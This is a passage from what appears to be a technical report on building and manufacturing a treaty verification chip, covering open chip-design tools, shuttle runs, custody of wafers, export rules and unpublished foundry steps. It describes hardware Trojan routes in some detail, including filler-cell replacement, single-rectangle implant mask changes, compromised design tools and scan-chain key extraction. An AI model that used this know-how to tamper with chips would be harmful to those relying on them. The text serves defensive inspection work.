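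Open flows have been slow to make equivalence a routine check. OpenLane, the older flow, removed its equivalence step, as *Remove LEC* records. LibreLane has a place for EQY, but the summary that ends its tutorial run covers only antenna rules (limits on the charge that wires collect during manufacture), LVS and design rules. According to OpenROAD, its reference scripts offer an optional equivalence check on the changes made to repair timing. Cohen (2026), in *global LEC check*, proposed extending that check to run from the synthesised netlist to the final one. The maintainers had not merged the proposal by June 2026, and EQY would still be needed to check the step from RTL to netlist.

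The two routes work best together, since a rebuild would expose the idle register and an equivalence proof would expose most changes made by a compromised tool. Equivalence is also more practical if the foundry asks for a late correction, because the tools don't have to reproduce a hand edit. The parties can run an XOR between the old and new layouts, inspect the few shapes that changed, and repeat LVS.

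### One cell and its files

All of these proofs assume that each standard cell behaves as its files describe. One such cell, SKY130's sky130_fd_sc_hd__and4_4, sets its output, X, to 1 only when all four inputs, A to D, are 1. The final "4" in its name means that its output stage is stronger than the basic version's. Much like the cells in IHP's library, it comes as several files, and each can contain a different kind of error.

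Magic can extract the cell's transistors from the shapes in its layout, and Netgen can compare them with the cell's published transistor netlist. In the tutorial's report on the whole encryption block, the entry for this cell lists nine compared pins: four inputs, one output, two for power and two for the silicon the transistors sit in. Matching pins show that the cell is connected properly, but the transistors inside must be compared separately.

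**Transistor netlist.** In its simplest form, a four-input AND gate is a four-input NAND gate followed by an inverter. It has ten transistors, and the inverter's two are widened or repeated for extra drive strength. An engineer can read this circuit in a few minutes, and a simulator can check its output against the logic function for all 16 input combinations. For larger libraries, Cadence's *Logic Equivalence Checking* describes a commercial tool that formally compares transistor circuits with their logic models.

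Synthesis and equivalence tools both use the description of each cell's logic function. SkyWater's version is written for simulation and Yosys cannot read all of it, so Engelhardt's colleague Jannis Harder wrote a script to adapt it. The script assumes that the power supply is always good and replaces a few storage elements with hand-written versions. The adapted models need checking against the transistors, because the proof applies to the chip only if they match its cells.

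The **timing file** gives the cell's delay for a range of input speeds and output loads, at each combination of voltage, temperature and manufacturing variation. Anyone with the device models can recalculate these delays by simulating the transistor netlist. An error in the file leaves the chip's logic correct but can make the chip fail at full speed, or only when it is hot.

The router relies only on the outline file, so if that file omits a piece of metal, the router may run a wire across it. KLayout checks that every outline in the design has a matching layout, and a design-rule check or a layout-versus-schematic (LVS) check of the finished block should catch a short circuit.

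Two governments can check the library once instead of repeating the work for every chip. They can record a cryptographic hash of each file and use the same files for years. They could also leave out cells they find hard to analyse, since a synthesis tool can build any logic from a small selection of cells.

### Memory and analogue blocks

Macros fit this scheme less well because an equivalence checker normally treats a memory as a black box. It proves that the right wires go in and out but does not check that the contents work correctly.

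A 32-kilobyte memory holds 262,144 bits, so nobody can simulate every state as they can for a logic gate. Its read circuits are partly analogue. They amplify a small voltage difference between two wires, and reading a bit correctly depends on timing, temperature and the exact size of the transistors. Foundries also often let designers pack memory cells more tightly than the general design rules allow, so an open rule checker has to make exceptions for them. The memory's regular layout helps somewhat, because inspectors can study one storage cell closely, confirm that the rest are identical copies, and then concentrate on the control circuits around the edge.

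A random number generator is even harder to check because it has no correct output to compare with. A slight imbalance between two transistors could make its numbers predictable to whoever introduced the imbalance. Statistical tests on finished chips will find crude faults, but a well-designed pseudorandom generator passes them all.

Closed versions of some of these blocks exist for IHP's process. Design & Reuse's *IHP, eMemory and its subsidiary PUFsecurity Break Ground on Open Access* (2025) announced free access to write-once memory and to a block that derives keys from variation between transistors, but only for non-commercial academic research. Treaty chips would need different terms, and inspectors would need to see the layouts.

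Such blocks often stay closed for legal reasons. In *End-to-end open-source IC design*, Gürkaynak describes a clock generator that the group at ETH Zurich has made in several commercial processes and would like to give away, but cannot without permission from the foundry, the owner of the standard cells and the maker of the design tools. An open kit removes the first two obstacles, but the tool maker's permission may still be needed. The students who redrew IHP's cell library used commercial tools, and Gürkaynak jokes in the slides about the "fun with legal" that followed.

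### Basilisk

The largest test of the open flow so far is Basilisk, a 64-bit RISC-V processor from the same group, made in IHP's 130-nanometre process. It has enough memory control, USB and video circuitry to run Linux, covers 34 square millimetres and contains the equivalent of 2.7 million simple gates. Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Basilisk*, measured a top speed of 62 megahertz at the normal 1.2 volts and 102 megahertz at 1.64 volts.

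The standard open tools were inadequate at first. Scheffler, Sauter and colleagues (2024) report in *Basilisk* that Yosys produced a circuit that could run at only 33 megahertz. They improved the way Yosys handles multiplexers, added a table of precomputed logic blocks and supplied better arithmetic units, which raised the predicted speed to 77 megahertz and cut the logic from 1.8 to 1.1 million gates. Tuning OpenROAD reduced the die from 39 to 34 square millimetres. The area and delay were still up to 50 percent worse than with a commercial tool, but a verification chip could easily tolerate that.

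Basilisk's RTL, synthesis and routing tools, process design kit, standard cells and memory layouts are all open. Scheffler and colleagues timed their netlists with a commercial tool, which affects the reported numbers but not the layout. According to Gürkaynak, ETH Zurich's chip-design course, which uses the same process and tools, still relied on closed programs for design-rule checks, LVS and test patterns in 2025.

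Scheffler and colleagues say that outsiders should be able to reproduce the layout and verify its logic against the RTL. Neither Basilisk paper reports that anyone has done so. Reproducing the layout would not take much computing. Synthesis took a little over two hours, and placement and routing another 24, on a processor model from 2012. The whole flow took about an hour for a simple microcontroller. A signing chip would be closer in size to the microcontroller, so each government could rebuild it dozens of times while looking for the cause of a mismatch.

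### The HEP security module

Basilisk has no security hardware. A German research project called HEP, which included IHP, built a hardware security module, which is much closer to a verification chip. The module holds keys and performs cryptography without releasing them. It combines a small RISC-V processor with an encryption accelerator. *Evaluating an open-source hardware approach from HDL to GDS*, by Henkes, Reith and colleagues, describes the first versions.

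HEP began in March 2021, before IHP had an open kit, so these chips used open design files and mostly open tools on a closed kit. The team needed commercial software to insert the scan chain, which links a chip's registers so that a tester can read and set them. Closed tools did the design-rule check and LVS, and found no errors in the layout that the open tools made. IHP added the metal fill itself.

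The first chip measured 11.5 square millimetres, of which 10.2 were memory, so nearly nine-tenths of its area was in macros whose contents a gate-level proof would not check. The chip needed this much memory partly because the team had no open non-volatile memory and had to keep the firmware in SRAM. It also lacked a random number generator because the team had no suitable open one. The target speed was only 25 megahertz because a fault involving the memory block had forced the team to switch off the part of OpenLane that chooses cell sizes.

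The open source code helped the team formally prove properties of the processor and find several obscure bugs, some previously unknown. For later chips, they wrote a tool that automatically splits secret values into random shares, so that power consumption reveals less about the key. When they published, they had tested this protection on programmable chips but not yet on their own silicon.

A scan chain would let inspectors test the inside of a treaty chip without destroying it, but anyone holding the chip may use it to read out the key. In their work on scan chains, Henkes and colleagues located individual registers with optical probes and extracted data from them even where access to the test mode was restricted. Equivalence checks usually assume that the test mode is off, so they do not cover this path. Leaving out the scan chain would be safer for the key but would make factory testing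 slower and less thorough.

In *hsm*, HEP-Alliance later published a build configuration for the module on IHP's open kit. It includes eight 32-kilobyte memories and a warning about routing trouble on one side of the chip. This configuration is probably the best starting point available for governments that want to practice this stage.

### Leaving little room for additions

An agreed layout can also make it harder for the foundry to cheat. The easiest way to add a Trojan is to replace filler cells, which do nothing, so a functional test would not detect their removal. Open flows tend to leave many of them. In the tutorial's encryption block, filler makes up 97,238 of 135,258 cells and just over half of the cell area. Basilisk's logic fills only 55 percent of its core.

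Eslami, Perez and Pagliarini (2023), in *SALSy*, tried to close such gaps. They developed their methods for a contest that used an open 45-nanometre library and counted any run of at least 20 adjacent free or removable cell positions as exploitable. Four teams tied for first place by covering the whole design with a single sheet of metal, which gave a perfect security score but would not stop an attacker.

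Eslami and colleagues then tested their methods on a 1-square-millimetre chip in a commercial 65-nanometre process. The chip held ordinary and protected versions of four encryption circuits. They packed the protected versions more tightly and used a program to insert buffers into the remaining gaps. Exploitable regions disappeared in two of the circuits and fell by 95 and 90 percent in the other two. Operating power rose by at most about 2 percent, although leakage rose by 16 percent in one circuit.

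Several methods that had worked in the contest failed on the real process. For example, doubling up the connections between metal layers broke the commercial design rules, and wiring became very difficult above 90 percent density. The team concluded that security research based only on open kits can be misleading, because commercial kits are more detailed. This criticism applies most to kits like the contest's, which match no factory. SKY130 and IHP's kits match real factory processes, so testing a method on them is fairer.

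The scores also make the defence look somewhat stronger than it is. Eslami and colleagues admit that a small Trojan needs only a few positions, well under the threshold of 20. They considered only added circuitry, so their results don't cover a foundry that swaps one cell for another. Still, an attacker who has to remove a working buffer leaves a change that inspectors can see when they compare the chip with the layout, and may also upset the timing. The overhead is low enough that a verification chip should use the method by default. Somebody would first have to adapt it to OpenROAD, because the published scripts run in a commercial tool.

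### When the tools are suspect

The tools are large programs that depend on many others, and an attacker who compromises one of those could change a chip without touching its RTL. In *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026) derived 717 possible attacks from a general model of design software, rated 60 of them highly feasible and demonstrated three on a flow of open tools. The total mostly reflects how finely they divided the categories, but the demonstrations show that such attacks can work. Closed tools are also at risk because they include open-source components too, and their customers have fewer ways to look for a compromise.

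Hashmat and colleagues compared the attacks with an established guide to securing software supply chains. They found existing defences weakest where tools use unvalidated outside components and where one tool passes files to another. Two governments have an unusual advantage here because they have the resources to do everything twice.

The parties should first choose a version of each tool and its dependencies, review the source code, sign it and store their own copies. Each party then compiles everything itself, offline, instead of downloading finished programs. This stops an attacker from replacing a component later, but does not protect against malicious code that the reviewers missed.

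Separate tools deal with that problem better, provided they are truly independent. Magic and KLayout check each other's GDSII, but both start from OpenROAD's output, so their agreement does not verify the routing. Similarly, EQY uses Yosys to read both the RTL and the netlist, so a tampered Yosys could add a Trojan during synthesis and then hide it from the proof. keplertech's *kepler-formal* is a separate open checker, but it requires registers and their names to stay the same, so it is better suited to comparing two netlists than to comparing a netlist with the original RTL.

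Closed software can fill this gap without making the design less open. A government can run a commercial or secret equivalence checker in its own laboratory and share only the result. If the checker finds a difference, it produces an input for which the RTL and the netlist disagree, and the other government can confirm the disagreement in any simulator. Neither side has to trust the other's tool, and an attacker would have to compromise both governments' checkers in the same way, without knowing what one of them is.

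When both governments are satisfied, they sign the hash of the final GDSII file, so any later change to the layout invalidates the signatures.

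## Having the chip made on a shared wafer run

Once both governments have signed the layout, they need a factory to make the chip. A set of masks costs the same for twenty chips as for a million, so people who need only a few usually share a set. In a shuttle, or multi-project wafer run, many designers submit chips together and split the cost of the masks, as Zero to ASIC Course's *Shuttle* describes.

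The machine that exposes a wafer prints the same rectangle repeatedly until the wafer is full. The organiser of a shuttle divides this rectangle into slots and sells them to different customers. After the deadline, the organiser checks the layouts, arranges them side by side in one file and sends it to the foundry, which processes it like a single design. Each finished wafer holds dozens of copies of every customer's chip, and a saw cuts them apart.

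From 2020 to 2023, Google paid for the first shuttles on an open kit. Designers filled all 40 slots on the first shuttle during a 30-day submission period, according to SkyWater and Efabless' *First Google-Sponsored MPW Shuttle Launched at SkyWater*. A public archive at foss-eda-tools still lists the designs slot by slot. Most designers now pay for their own slots.

### Who holds the layout and the dies

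The clearest public record of a shuttle comes from wafer.space, a Singapore company that Tim Ansell started after leaving Google. The plan in its *GF180MCU Run 1* gave designers until 3 December 2025 to submit their layouts and allowed two days to get the combined file to GlobalFoundries. The wafers were due back at the end of February, and the dies were to ship on 15 March. The wafers spent 12 weeks at the foundry, and in mid-April wafer.space reported that it had received them, already cut, and was sorting the dies.

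The layout or the chips can change hands seven times on such a run:

| Handover | What changes hands | What the governments can do |
|---|---|---|
| Designer to organiser | The signed layout | Have the organiser confirm the file's hash |
| Organiser to foundry | One file with every customer's design | Compare their slot with the signed layout |
| Foundry to mask house, if separate | Mask patterns, and later the masks | Very little on ordinary terms |
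| Foundry to dicing contractor | Finished wafers | Count, number and seal the wafers |
| Dicing contractor to organiser | Cut wafers, held together by tape | Check the seals and watch the sorting |
| Organiser to packaging company | Loose dies | Keep some dies back unpackaged |
| Organiser or shop to buyer | Dies in reels, trays or packages | Choose at random which ones to open |

Some of these companies are easy to overlook. IHP made one recent chip for Tiny Tapeout, a company that combines many small designs on one die, but another firm, Swissbit, packaged it (Tiny Tapeout, 2026). At wafer.space, a robot picks up each die, inspects it and puts it on a reel (Ansell, *wafer.space GF180MCU Run 2*). Whoever controls that robot decides which dies each customer gets, so a cheating state could use it to send unaltered dies to the inspectors and altered ones to the data centres.

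The organiser's combined file should also be checked, because a dishonest employee could swap one layout for another in those two days. The governments can ask for only their slot from the file, which protects the other customers' secrets, and run an XOR against the layout they signed. The foundry then has to confirm that the combined file it received has the same hash.

This comparison will show some differences even if everyone is honest, because organisers add their own shapes. Cadence, which also runs a shuttle for SKY130, puts a seal ring around each design. ChipFoundry, the main organiser for SKY130, places each customer's design inside a ready-made frame called Caravel, with its own RISC-V processor. The frame makes a new chip easier to test, but on a verification chip it would be a second computer that both governments would have to study. Its source is public, so they could at least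 include it in the layout they sign.

IHP's open runs are the best documented. Herman (2026), in *Open-Silicon MPW March 2026 Documentation*, tells designers to submit a public repository that contains the final layout, the netlist, a licence and the exact version of the kit. Anyone can therefore see what each designer asked IHP to make. IHP also accepts closed designs at a higher price, so the public repositories may not cover every design on the wafer.

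Inspectors can avoid the dicing and sorting steps by taking a whole wafer. On its second run, wafer.space sold uncut wafers carrying every customer's design for $2,000 each to anyone who had bought a slot. If the treaty chip had been on that run, a rival government could have bought the cheapest slot for $4,500 and a wafer, and so obtained dozens of copies of the chip without going through the government that ordered it. But an order of 1,000 dies comes from many wafers, and the seller chooses which one the buyer gets, so inspectors should insist on choosing the wafer themselves.

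A government might also hope to hide its order among orders from students and hobbyists. That is unlikely to work for long, because the treaty chip's layout is public and the foundry can search the combined file for it.

### The programmes in December 2026

The table shows the main programmes as of early December 2026. The prices come from wafer.space's *Budget silicon manufacturing*, SkyWater's *Lowering Barriers to Silicon* (for Cadence's service), and Europractice, a European broker that sells space on many foundries' runs. Most of the waiting times and 2027 dates come from the run list of Tiny Tapeout, which buys from three of the programmes.

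| Programme | Price | Dies | Wait after the deadline | Next dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wafer.space, GF180MCU | $8,000 for 20.1 mm², $5,000 for half, $3,000 for a quarter | 1,000 | About 5 months | Buy by 9 December, submit by 16 December 2026; next Tiny Tapeout deadline April 2027 |
| ChipFoundry, SKY130 | Efabless charged $9,750 for a slot in 2021 | 100 packaged on Efabless's terms | 6 to 9 months | Tiny Tapeout deadlines in May, September and December 2027 |
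| Cadence, SKY130 | $10,000 for up to 18.6 mm² | 40 | About 3 months planned in 2025 | Second run closed in January 2026 |
| IHP, SG13G2 open run | €2,800 per mm² | 20 or 40 | About 8 months | One date in 2026 |
| IHP, SG13CMOS and SG13CMOS5L open runs | €1,500 per mm², falling to €1,000 | 20 or 40 | About 6 months | Three dates in 2026; Tiny Tapeout plans an IHP run for March 2027 |
| ICsprout, 55 nm | $1,400 to $5,600 per mm² in 2025 | Not announced | Not announced | No regular public schedule |
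| Tiny Tapeout | €300 for a recent development kit | One shared chip per kit | 5 to 11 months | GF180MCU on 7 December 2026 |

**wafer.space** supplies far more chips for the money than the others. A full slot at the standard rate costs $8,000 on the third run, up from $7,500 on the second. Tiny Tapeout's *wafer.space GF180* reports that its first design from the service worked. The kit doesn't specify where chips are made, but GlobalFoundries makes these in Singapore. Singapore is not a treaty ally of the United States or China, so it has a better claim than Germany to be neutral ground, although GlobalFoundries is an American company and has to obey American law.

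Two former Efabless executives, Jeff DiCorpo and Mohamed Kassem, founded **ChipFoundry** in 2025. A run goes ahead only if customers fill at least half the slots, according to Tiny Tapeout's announcement of the service. ChipFoundry decides two months before the deadline and moves everyone to the next run if too few slots are filled. It decided early to go ahead with its September 2025 run, once it had enough orders to cover its costs, according to Tiny Tapeout's *ChipFoundry Sky130 Shuttle Confirmed*. A treaty body could guarantee a run by buying the empty slots itself.

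IHP charges less for designs that their owners publish. Europractice lists SG13G2 at €2,800 per square millimetre for an open design and €5,840 for a closed one on the same run. The open price applies only if all customers together book more than 100 square millimetres, and the lowest CMOS price requires more than 150. Customers can also rent a wafer for measurements (Grabinski, 2025, *Low Cost Open Source MPW Access with IHP 130nm BiCMOS OpenPDK*).

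F-Si's price range for **ICsprout** dates from 2025, before the kit's release. At those prices, a ten-square-millimetre design would cost between $14,000 and $56,000.

A **Tiny Tapeout** chip is too crowded to serve as a verification chip. The latest one on SKY130 combines 211 designs, and on GF180MCU the company aims for about 1,000 standard cells in each customer's tile. For a few hundred euros, though, an inspection team can buy such a chip from a foundry it is interested in and practice matching it to published files.

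GlobalFoundries also has its own shared runs for GF180MCU. Europractice sells space on them at €913 per square millimetre and charges for at least six square millimetres. The GF180MCU PDK's *Manufacturing* also describes other routes, including wafer.space and Tiny Tapeout.

All these waiting times are estimates, and chips often arrive later. In September 2025, Tiny Tapeout (2025) expected the chips from that month's ChipFoundry run in February 2026, but its run list now gives 7 May. IHP estimates eight months for SG13G2, but Tiny Tapeout's recent IHP chips have taken nine to eleven, partly because of packaging. Such delays are harmless to most customers, but a state could use one as cover for altering a treaty chip, because three more months would not seem suspicious.

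### What it costs to destroy samples

The number of dies matters more to an inspector than to an ordinary customer, because the inspector has to destroy some of them. A verification chip of ten square millimetres on SG13G2 costs €28,000, at €2,800 per square millimetre. IHP's offer of August 2025, which Herman presented, included 20 bare dies, so each die cost €1,400. If inspectors destroy ten, the other ten have in effect cost €2,800 each.

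Europractice's 2026 list gives 40 dies as the default for IHP's runs but has no separate figure for the open ones. A buyer should therefore get the number in writing. With 40 dies, the price per chip falls by half:

| Purchase | Total | Dies | Cost per die | Cost per remaining die after opening ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG13G2, 10 mm², 2025 offer | €28,000 | 20 | €1,400 | €2,800 |
| SG13G2, 10 mm², 2026 default | €28,000 | 40 | €700 | €933 |
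| SG13CMOS5L, 10 mm², 2026 default | €15,000 | 40 | €375 | €500 |
| Cadence on SKY130, up to 18.6 mm² | $10,000 | 40 | $250 | $333 |
| wafer.space full slot, 20.1 mm² | $8,000 | 1,000 | $8 | $8.08 |

The early wafer.space slots cost $7,000 for the same 1,000 dies. Tiny Tapeout wrote in *Wafer.space* that this is about ten times as many chips as it receives from SkyWater and IHP. It expects to fit only about half as much circuitry per unit area on GF180MCU as on SKY130, so the table uses a full slot for a fair comparison with ten square millimetres at 130 nanometres.

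GF180MCU's density also limits what fits in a slot. HEP's first security module took up 11.5 square millimetres at IHP and would probably be slightly too large for a full slot on GF180MCU, so its designers would have to cut the memory or simplify the firmware.

A government could easily afford any of these sums. But inspectors need to examine enough dies to catch an alteration to only part of the batch, and a purchase of 20 or 40 would leave very few to install afterwards. Buying ten times the area at IHP would provide more copies, at ten times the price. With 1,000 dies from one slot, the two governments could take 100 apart in their own laboratories, keep 100 in sealed storage for later disputes and still have 800 to use.

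### Who may buy

Wafer.space has the loosest terms. It sells to universities, start-ups and hobbyists and lets customers keep their designs closed. Crowd Supply, an American sales platform, handles the orders and makes buyers responsible for insurance and tariffs. Cadence requires a signed legal agreement and a layout that passes Cadence's own commercial checking program.

IHP's conditions are tighter. Customers on its open runs must sign a participation agreement and supply export-control information when they register. Europractice says IHP's standard price is for companies' designs for education or publicly funded research. Prototypes of a treaty chip might qualify as publicly funded research, but a production batch for data centres probably would not.

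IHP's free runs in 2024 and 2025 were more restricted still, and were open only to non-commercial designs such as university research. Halfacree warned in *Tiny Tapeout Opens an IHP Shuttle for Your Open Source Chip Designs* that even the designers would get their chips only on a two-year loan. According to Tiny Tapeout, the terms of IHP's public funding also allowed the chips to go only to the EU and Switzerland. A Chinese or American team would presumably have to inspect those dies in Europe.

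Export law treats a published kit and a finished chip differently. The US Export Administration Regulations generally do not cover technology that its owner has made available to anyone, so an engineer in China can download SKY130 or a published layout without a licence. Encryption software has some extra conditions. But a wafer or die is a physical product, and publishing its design does not exempt it. Georgia Tech's *Export Questionnaire for Chip Fabrication* asks researchers for separate export classifications for the design data and the finished device. It also asks about encryption controls, which would matter for any chip that signs reports. Designers had to complete an export form even for the free Google runs, where every design was public, according to Efabless' *Deadline for MPW-6 is this Wednesday, 11:59pm pacific daylight time*.

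Under American export rules, the customer's identity matters more than the chip's technology. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence for most chips that go to Russia, and many Chinese state laboratories and military bodies are on lists that trigger a licence requirement for almost any American product. These rules can also apply to chips made abroad with American technology, possibly including those from GlobalFoundries' factory in Singapore. The best-known American chip controls are unlikely to be an obstacle. Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), for example, sets out extra checks for advanced computing chips, which use processes far newer than 130 nanometres.

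Other programmes have stricter terms. NW-AI Hub (2026), which runs an American shuttle at 28 nanometres, accepts only US entities and forbids them to send the chips abroad. UMS, a European maker of radio-frequency chips, says in its *FAQ Foundry* that customers outside the EU and a short list of allied countries need an individual export licence, which takes the French authorities about a month. Neither China nor Russia is on that list.

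Two governments that have signed a treaty can solve this by issuing a standing licence for verification chips. They should write the licence into the treaty, because if one side could revoke it alone, that side could cut off the other's supply of chips during a dispute, when inspections would matter most.

### The Efabless closure

Efabless organised the SKY130 shuttles until the first quarter of 2025, when it closed abruptly after a funding round fell through. Tom's Hardware's *Efabless shuts down, fate of Tiny Tapeout chip production projects unclear* quoted the company's explanation of "funding challenges". At the time, Tiny Tapeout's TT08 chip was waiting for packaging, TT09 was still inside SkyWater's factory, and designers were still submitting to TT10. Tiny Tapeout told customers in *Efabless shuts down* that it did not know whether it would receive TT08 and TT09, and offered refunds.

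ChipFoundry later acquired the TT08 chips and had them packaged. Tiny Tapeout received 100 packaged chips and 100 bare dies in September 2025, more than a year after the layout deadline. The previous chip, TT07, had taken less than six months. TT10 never went to a factory. Tiny Tapeout moved most of the digital designs from all three chips to IHP's process, which required new layouts, and also sent the designs to Cadence's first SKY130 run.

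What happened to TT09 is less clear. In September 2025 Tiny Tapeout thought SkyWater was unlikely to finish it, and the run list still gives no arrival date. Yet by the end of November 2026 Tiny Tapeout's shop was selling a TT09 development kit for €300. SkyWater may have finished the original wafers, or the kits may contain chips from Cadence's run, to which Tiny Tapeout had resubmitted the same design. A hobbyist has no reason to care which, but an inspector would have to reject any chip with such an uncertain history, since nobody could say which masks had printed it or who had held the wafers in the meantime.

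The public files remained available after the closure, and SkyWater could still run the process. The weak points were the customers' contracts and the custody of unfinished goods. For months it was unclear who would get the TT08 chips, until another company acquired them. If they had been verification chips, one of the rival governments could have tried to buy them, openly or through a front company.

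The market recovered only partly at first. Cadence offered a run within months, with 40 dies per slot, and ChipFoundry's first run came in September. Tiny Tapeout's *2025 Year in Review* reports that the company sent a record 12 chips to three factories that year. By then it had spread its orders across several foundries, which is sensible for a teaching business. A treaty chip cannot switch so easily, because a different foundry needs a different layout, which both governments would have to approve from scratch.

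A shuttle is cheap and good enough for prototypes and rehearsals. For the chips that go into data centres, the governments should contract directly with the foundry, own the wafers from the start and agree in advance who takes custody if any company in the chain fails. SkyWater runs some 130-nanometre shuttles itself, including two in the first half of 2026, but the governments could easily afford a whole run. Wafer.space's second campaign raised $167,500 from all its customers, which suggests that a dedicated run on GF180MCU might cost a few hundred thousand dollars at most. Inspectors would also no longer have to check the organiser, the shared file or the other customers' designs.

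## The foundry steps that stay unpublished

The masks a foundry uses never match the customer's layout exactly. After receiving the layout, the foundry checks it, adds its own shapes, computes extra layers and distorts many of the original shapes. It then makes the wafers using a recipe that no open kit contains. Nearly all of this is necessary, but it gives a dishonest foundry plausible excuses for a chip that differs from the layout both governments signed.

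*Brücken zur Technologie*, a chapter of a German textbook on chip layout (Lienig and Scheible, 2023), describes the usual additions to a layout. The chip needs a seal ring around its edge, fill, and process monitors, and it often also has a logo, a chip name and revision numbers. Software also enlarges or shrinks shapes to allow for the effects of processing.

| Step | What an honest foundry changes | Does it show in the finished die? | What would close the gap |
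|---|---|---|---|
| Final rule check | Asks for corrections to shapes that break a rule | Yes, as a difference from the signed layout | The full rule file and a log of corrections |
| Replacing placeholder cells | Swaps outlines for complete cells | Yes, but inspectors have no reference for it | The cell layouts, before manufacture |
| Fill | Adds dummy shapes | Yes | The fill script and its settings |
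| Implant masks | Computes them from the drawn layers | Not in ordinary microscope images | The derivation rules |
| Optical correction | Moves edges and adds small tabs | Barely, because printing cancels it out | The final mask data |
| Mask writing | Splits shapes and writes them on glass | Only through what the masks print | A signed hash of each mask file, and access to the masks |
| Process recipe | Tunes doses, times and temperatures | Partly, in layer thickness and electrical behaviour | The recipe, or process monitor data |
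| Test structures between dies | Adds its own circuits | No, because the saw destroys them | Monitor data and an uncut wafer |

### The final rule check and placeholder cells

IHP calls its public KLayout check only a precheck, as Herman warned designers, and runs its own check after submission. Its public pages list some of its reasons for rejecting designs. A design fails if any layer is too dense or too sparse, or if it uses a layer called NoDRC, which makes the checking software skip an area. Rejecting that layer is good for security, since a skipped area would be an obvious place to hide something.

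Publishing a foundry's full check is technically feasible. *Layout Verification Using Open-Source Software* (Krinke, 2024) describes a generator at Dresden University of Technology that produces comprehensive checks for commercial processes in a form that ordinary KLayout can run. The generator is closed, but a foundry can put the resulting checks in an open kit.

The rule check doesn't change the layout, so the risk lies in the corrections that follow. Even if the rule file stays secret, the governments can require the foundry to report the coordinates of each violation and leave the corrections to the designers, so that nobody at the foundry has a reason to edit the layout. The governments should also refuse placeholder cells, which would rule out ICsprout's kit as first released.

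### Fill

Foundries polish the wafer flat many times during manufacture, but the polishing is uneven if some areas contain much more metal than others. IHP's *Filler Generation* explains that sparse areas wear down too far and dense ones not far enough, which spoils the layers above. Fill prevents this by evening out the metal density.

Governments that run IHP's fill script themselves have to record the settings as well as the output, because designers can change the size and spacing of the fill shapes. Another open tool, gdsfill, also adds fill and can erase all of it from a layout. Erasing the fill makes two versions of a layout easier to compare. But if the tool identifies fill by its layer number, a foundry could put a Trojan's wires on that layer and the tool would delete them too, so inspectors should check what it removes.

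Designers who lack SkyWater's own fill generator can use a public substitute. Edwards's *generate_fill.py* describes its history. SkyWater's *Layers Reference* gives the sizes of the foundry's fill squares, called waffles. They measure 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 4.08 micrometres on a side in the layer that defines the transistors' active areas, and 0.48, 0.54 or 0.72 in the polysilicon layer, which forms the transistors' gates. An inspector could flag any fill shape that is another size or touches a wire. But the sizes don't determine where each square should be, so they are a weaker reference than a script.

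### Implant masks

For an inspector, the rules for implant masks are the most serious omission, because ordinary electron-microscope images do not show implants.

Ansell's *Fixup the naming in the mask table* corrects a table for SKY130 that shows two types of transistor can differ by a single mask. The standard 1.8-volt n-type transistor needs shapes on three masks: active area, gate and n-type implant. The low-threshold version, which switches on at a lower voltage, uses the same three and one more. An attacker could add one rectangle to that fourth mask to make a standard transistor faster and leakier without moving any visible edge. Doing this to one transistor in a matched pair could bias a random number generator.

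SkyWater thus discloses which masks each device uses, but not the exact calculation that produces their shapes. IHP goes further. IHP's *General*, a page about recognising devices in a layout, gives this formula for the n-type source and drain implant:

nSD = NOT (pSD OR nSD:block) OR nSD:drawing

The implant goes wherever the designer has drawn it, and everywhere else except where the designer has drawn the p-type implant or a blocking shape. IHP publishes this formula for software that extracts circuits, so the governments would need IHP to confirm that the masks follow it too. They would also need to know which implants each layer controls. According to IHP's *Layer Table*, the n-well layer alone sets the area for three implants: one that forms the well, one that adjusts the threshold voltage, and one that stops current from leaking underneath the transistor.

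GlobalFoundries cites its rules for generating mask shapes only by document number. Its *Mask Layer Numbering* lists 33 masks for GF180MCU, and 18 of them contain shapes that software generates under these rules. Six of the 18 contain only generated shapes, and four of those six are implant masks.

These rules are probably short logical expressions like IHP's. A well-equipped laboratory could work out most of them by measuring the doping in a few purchased chips, so keeping them secret protects little. If GlobalFoundries published them, each government could compute the implant masks itself and XOR them with the foundry's versions to find any differences.

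SkyWater's layer list contains another possible hiding place. Nine of its masks, including five for implants, have extra layers labelled "mask add" and "mask drop", which presumably add shapes to a mask or remove them after the main calculation. These layers have legitimate uses. For instance, a design rule in a copy of the kit identifies the one for polysilicon as optical correction. The governments should make sure the signed layout has nothing on these layers, and the foundry should disclose whatever it puts there.

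### Optical correction and the masks

Correction software moves the edges of shapes and adds small tabs to cancel the distortion of printing. SkyWater lets the correction for the polysilicon mask use a one-nanometre grid, finer than the five-nanometre grid of most drawn shapes. It also has a marker that turns off automatic correction, which it reserves for its own blocks and calibration structures. If the marker appears over part of the treaty chip, the foundry should explain why.

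If the foundry corrects the mask honestly, the die looks more like the layout, so inspectors can compare the two without seeing the mask data. A small dishonest correction is harder to detect. If the foundry narrows one gate by ten nanometres, the transistor leaks more, but the difference may be no larger than the normal variation between chips. Inspectors could find a consistent change by measuring the same gate on many dies, but only if they knew which gate to measure.

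Checking the final mask data would reveal larger changes before the foundry made any wafers. KLayout can enlarge every agreed shape by the largest correction the foundry says it uses, then subtract the result from the mask shapes. Anything left over is not accounted for by the agreed layout. Shrinking the agreed shapes and subtracting the mask shapes from them finds missing pieces. Some masks contain thin bars that help neighbouring lines print but don't print themselves, and the foundry would have to identify these. A ten-nanometre change would still pass these checks. To catch it, the governments would have to repeat the correction with the foundry's own software and settings, which may include a tool vendor's secrets.

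A foundry that refuses to show its mask data can still commit to it. Before the mask house starts work, the foundry gives both governments a signed hash of each mask file. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but if a die later looks wrong, the foundry has to produce a file with the same hash, so it can't draw a new one to match the altered chip. On a shared run each file also contains other customers' designs, so the foundry should hash every slot separately and then hash the list of those hashes. The governments also have to agree on the factory, because the masks can depend on it. GlobalFoundries notes that one mask is reversed, with chrome where there would otherwise be clear glass, depending on whether the wafers go through its Fab 2 or its Fab 6.

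A correct file can still lead to an incorrect mask, so the governments should ask to examine the masks as well. Mask patterns are usually four or five times larger than the features they print, and photographing a mask does not damage it. Inspectors could photograph the whole set before the run, compare it with the files, and seal it afterwards. The foundry could still secretly order a second set, so inspectors would still have to open finished chips.

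### The recipe and the test structures

SkyWater's kit lists the masks but leaves out the recipe. Inspectors need the recipe less than the masks, because most of its steps act on the whole wafer and the masks determine where they take effect. An attacker who wants to change one gate therefore has to change a mask or edit chips one at a time, which would be very slow.

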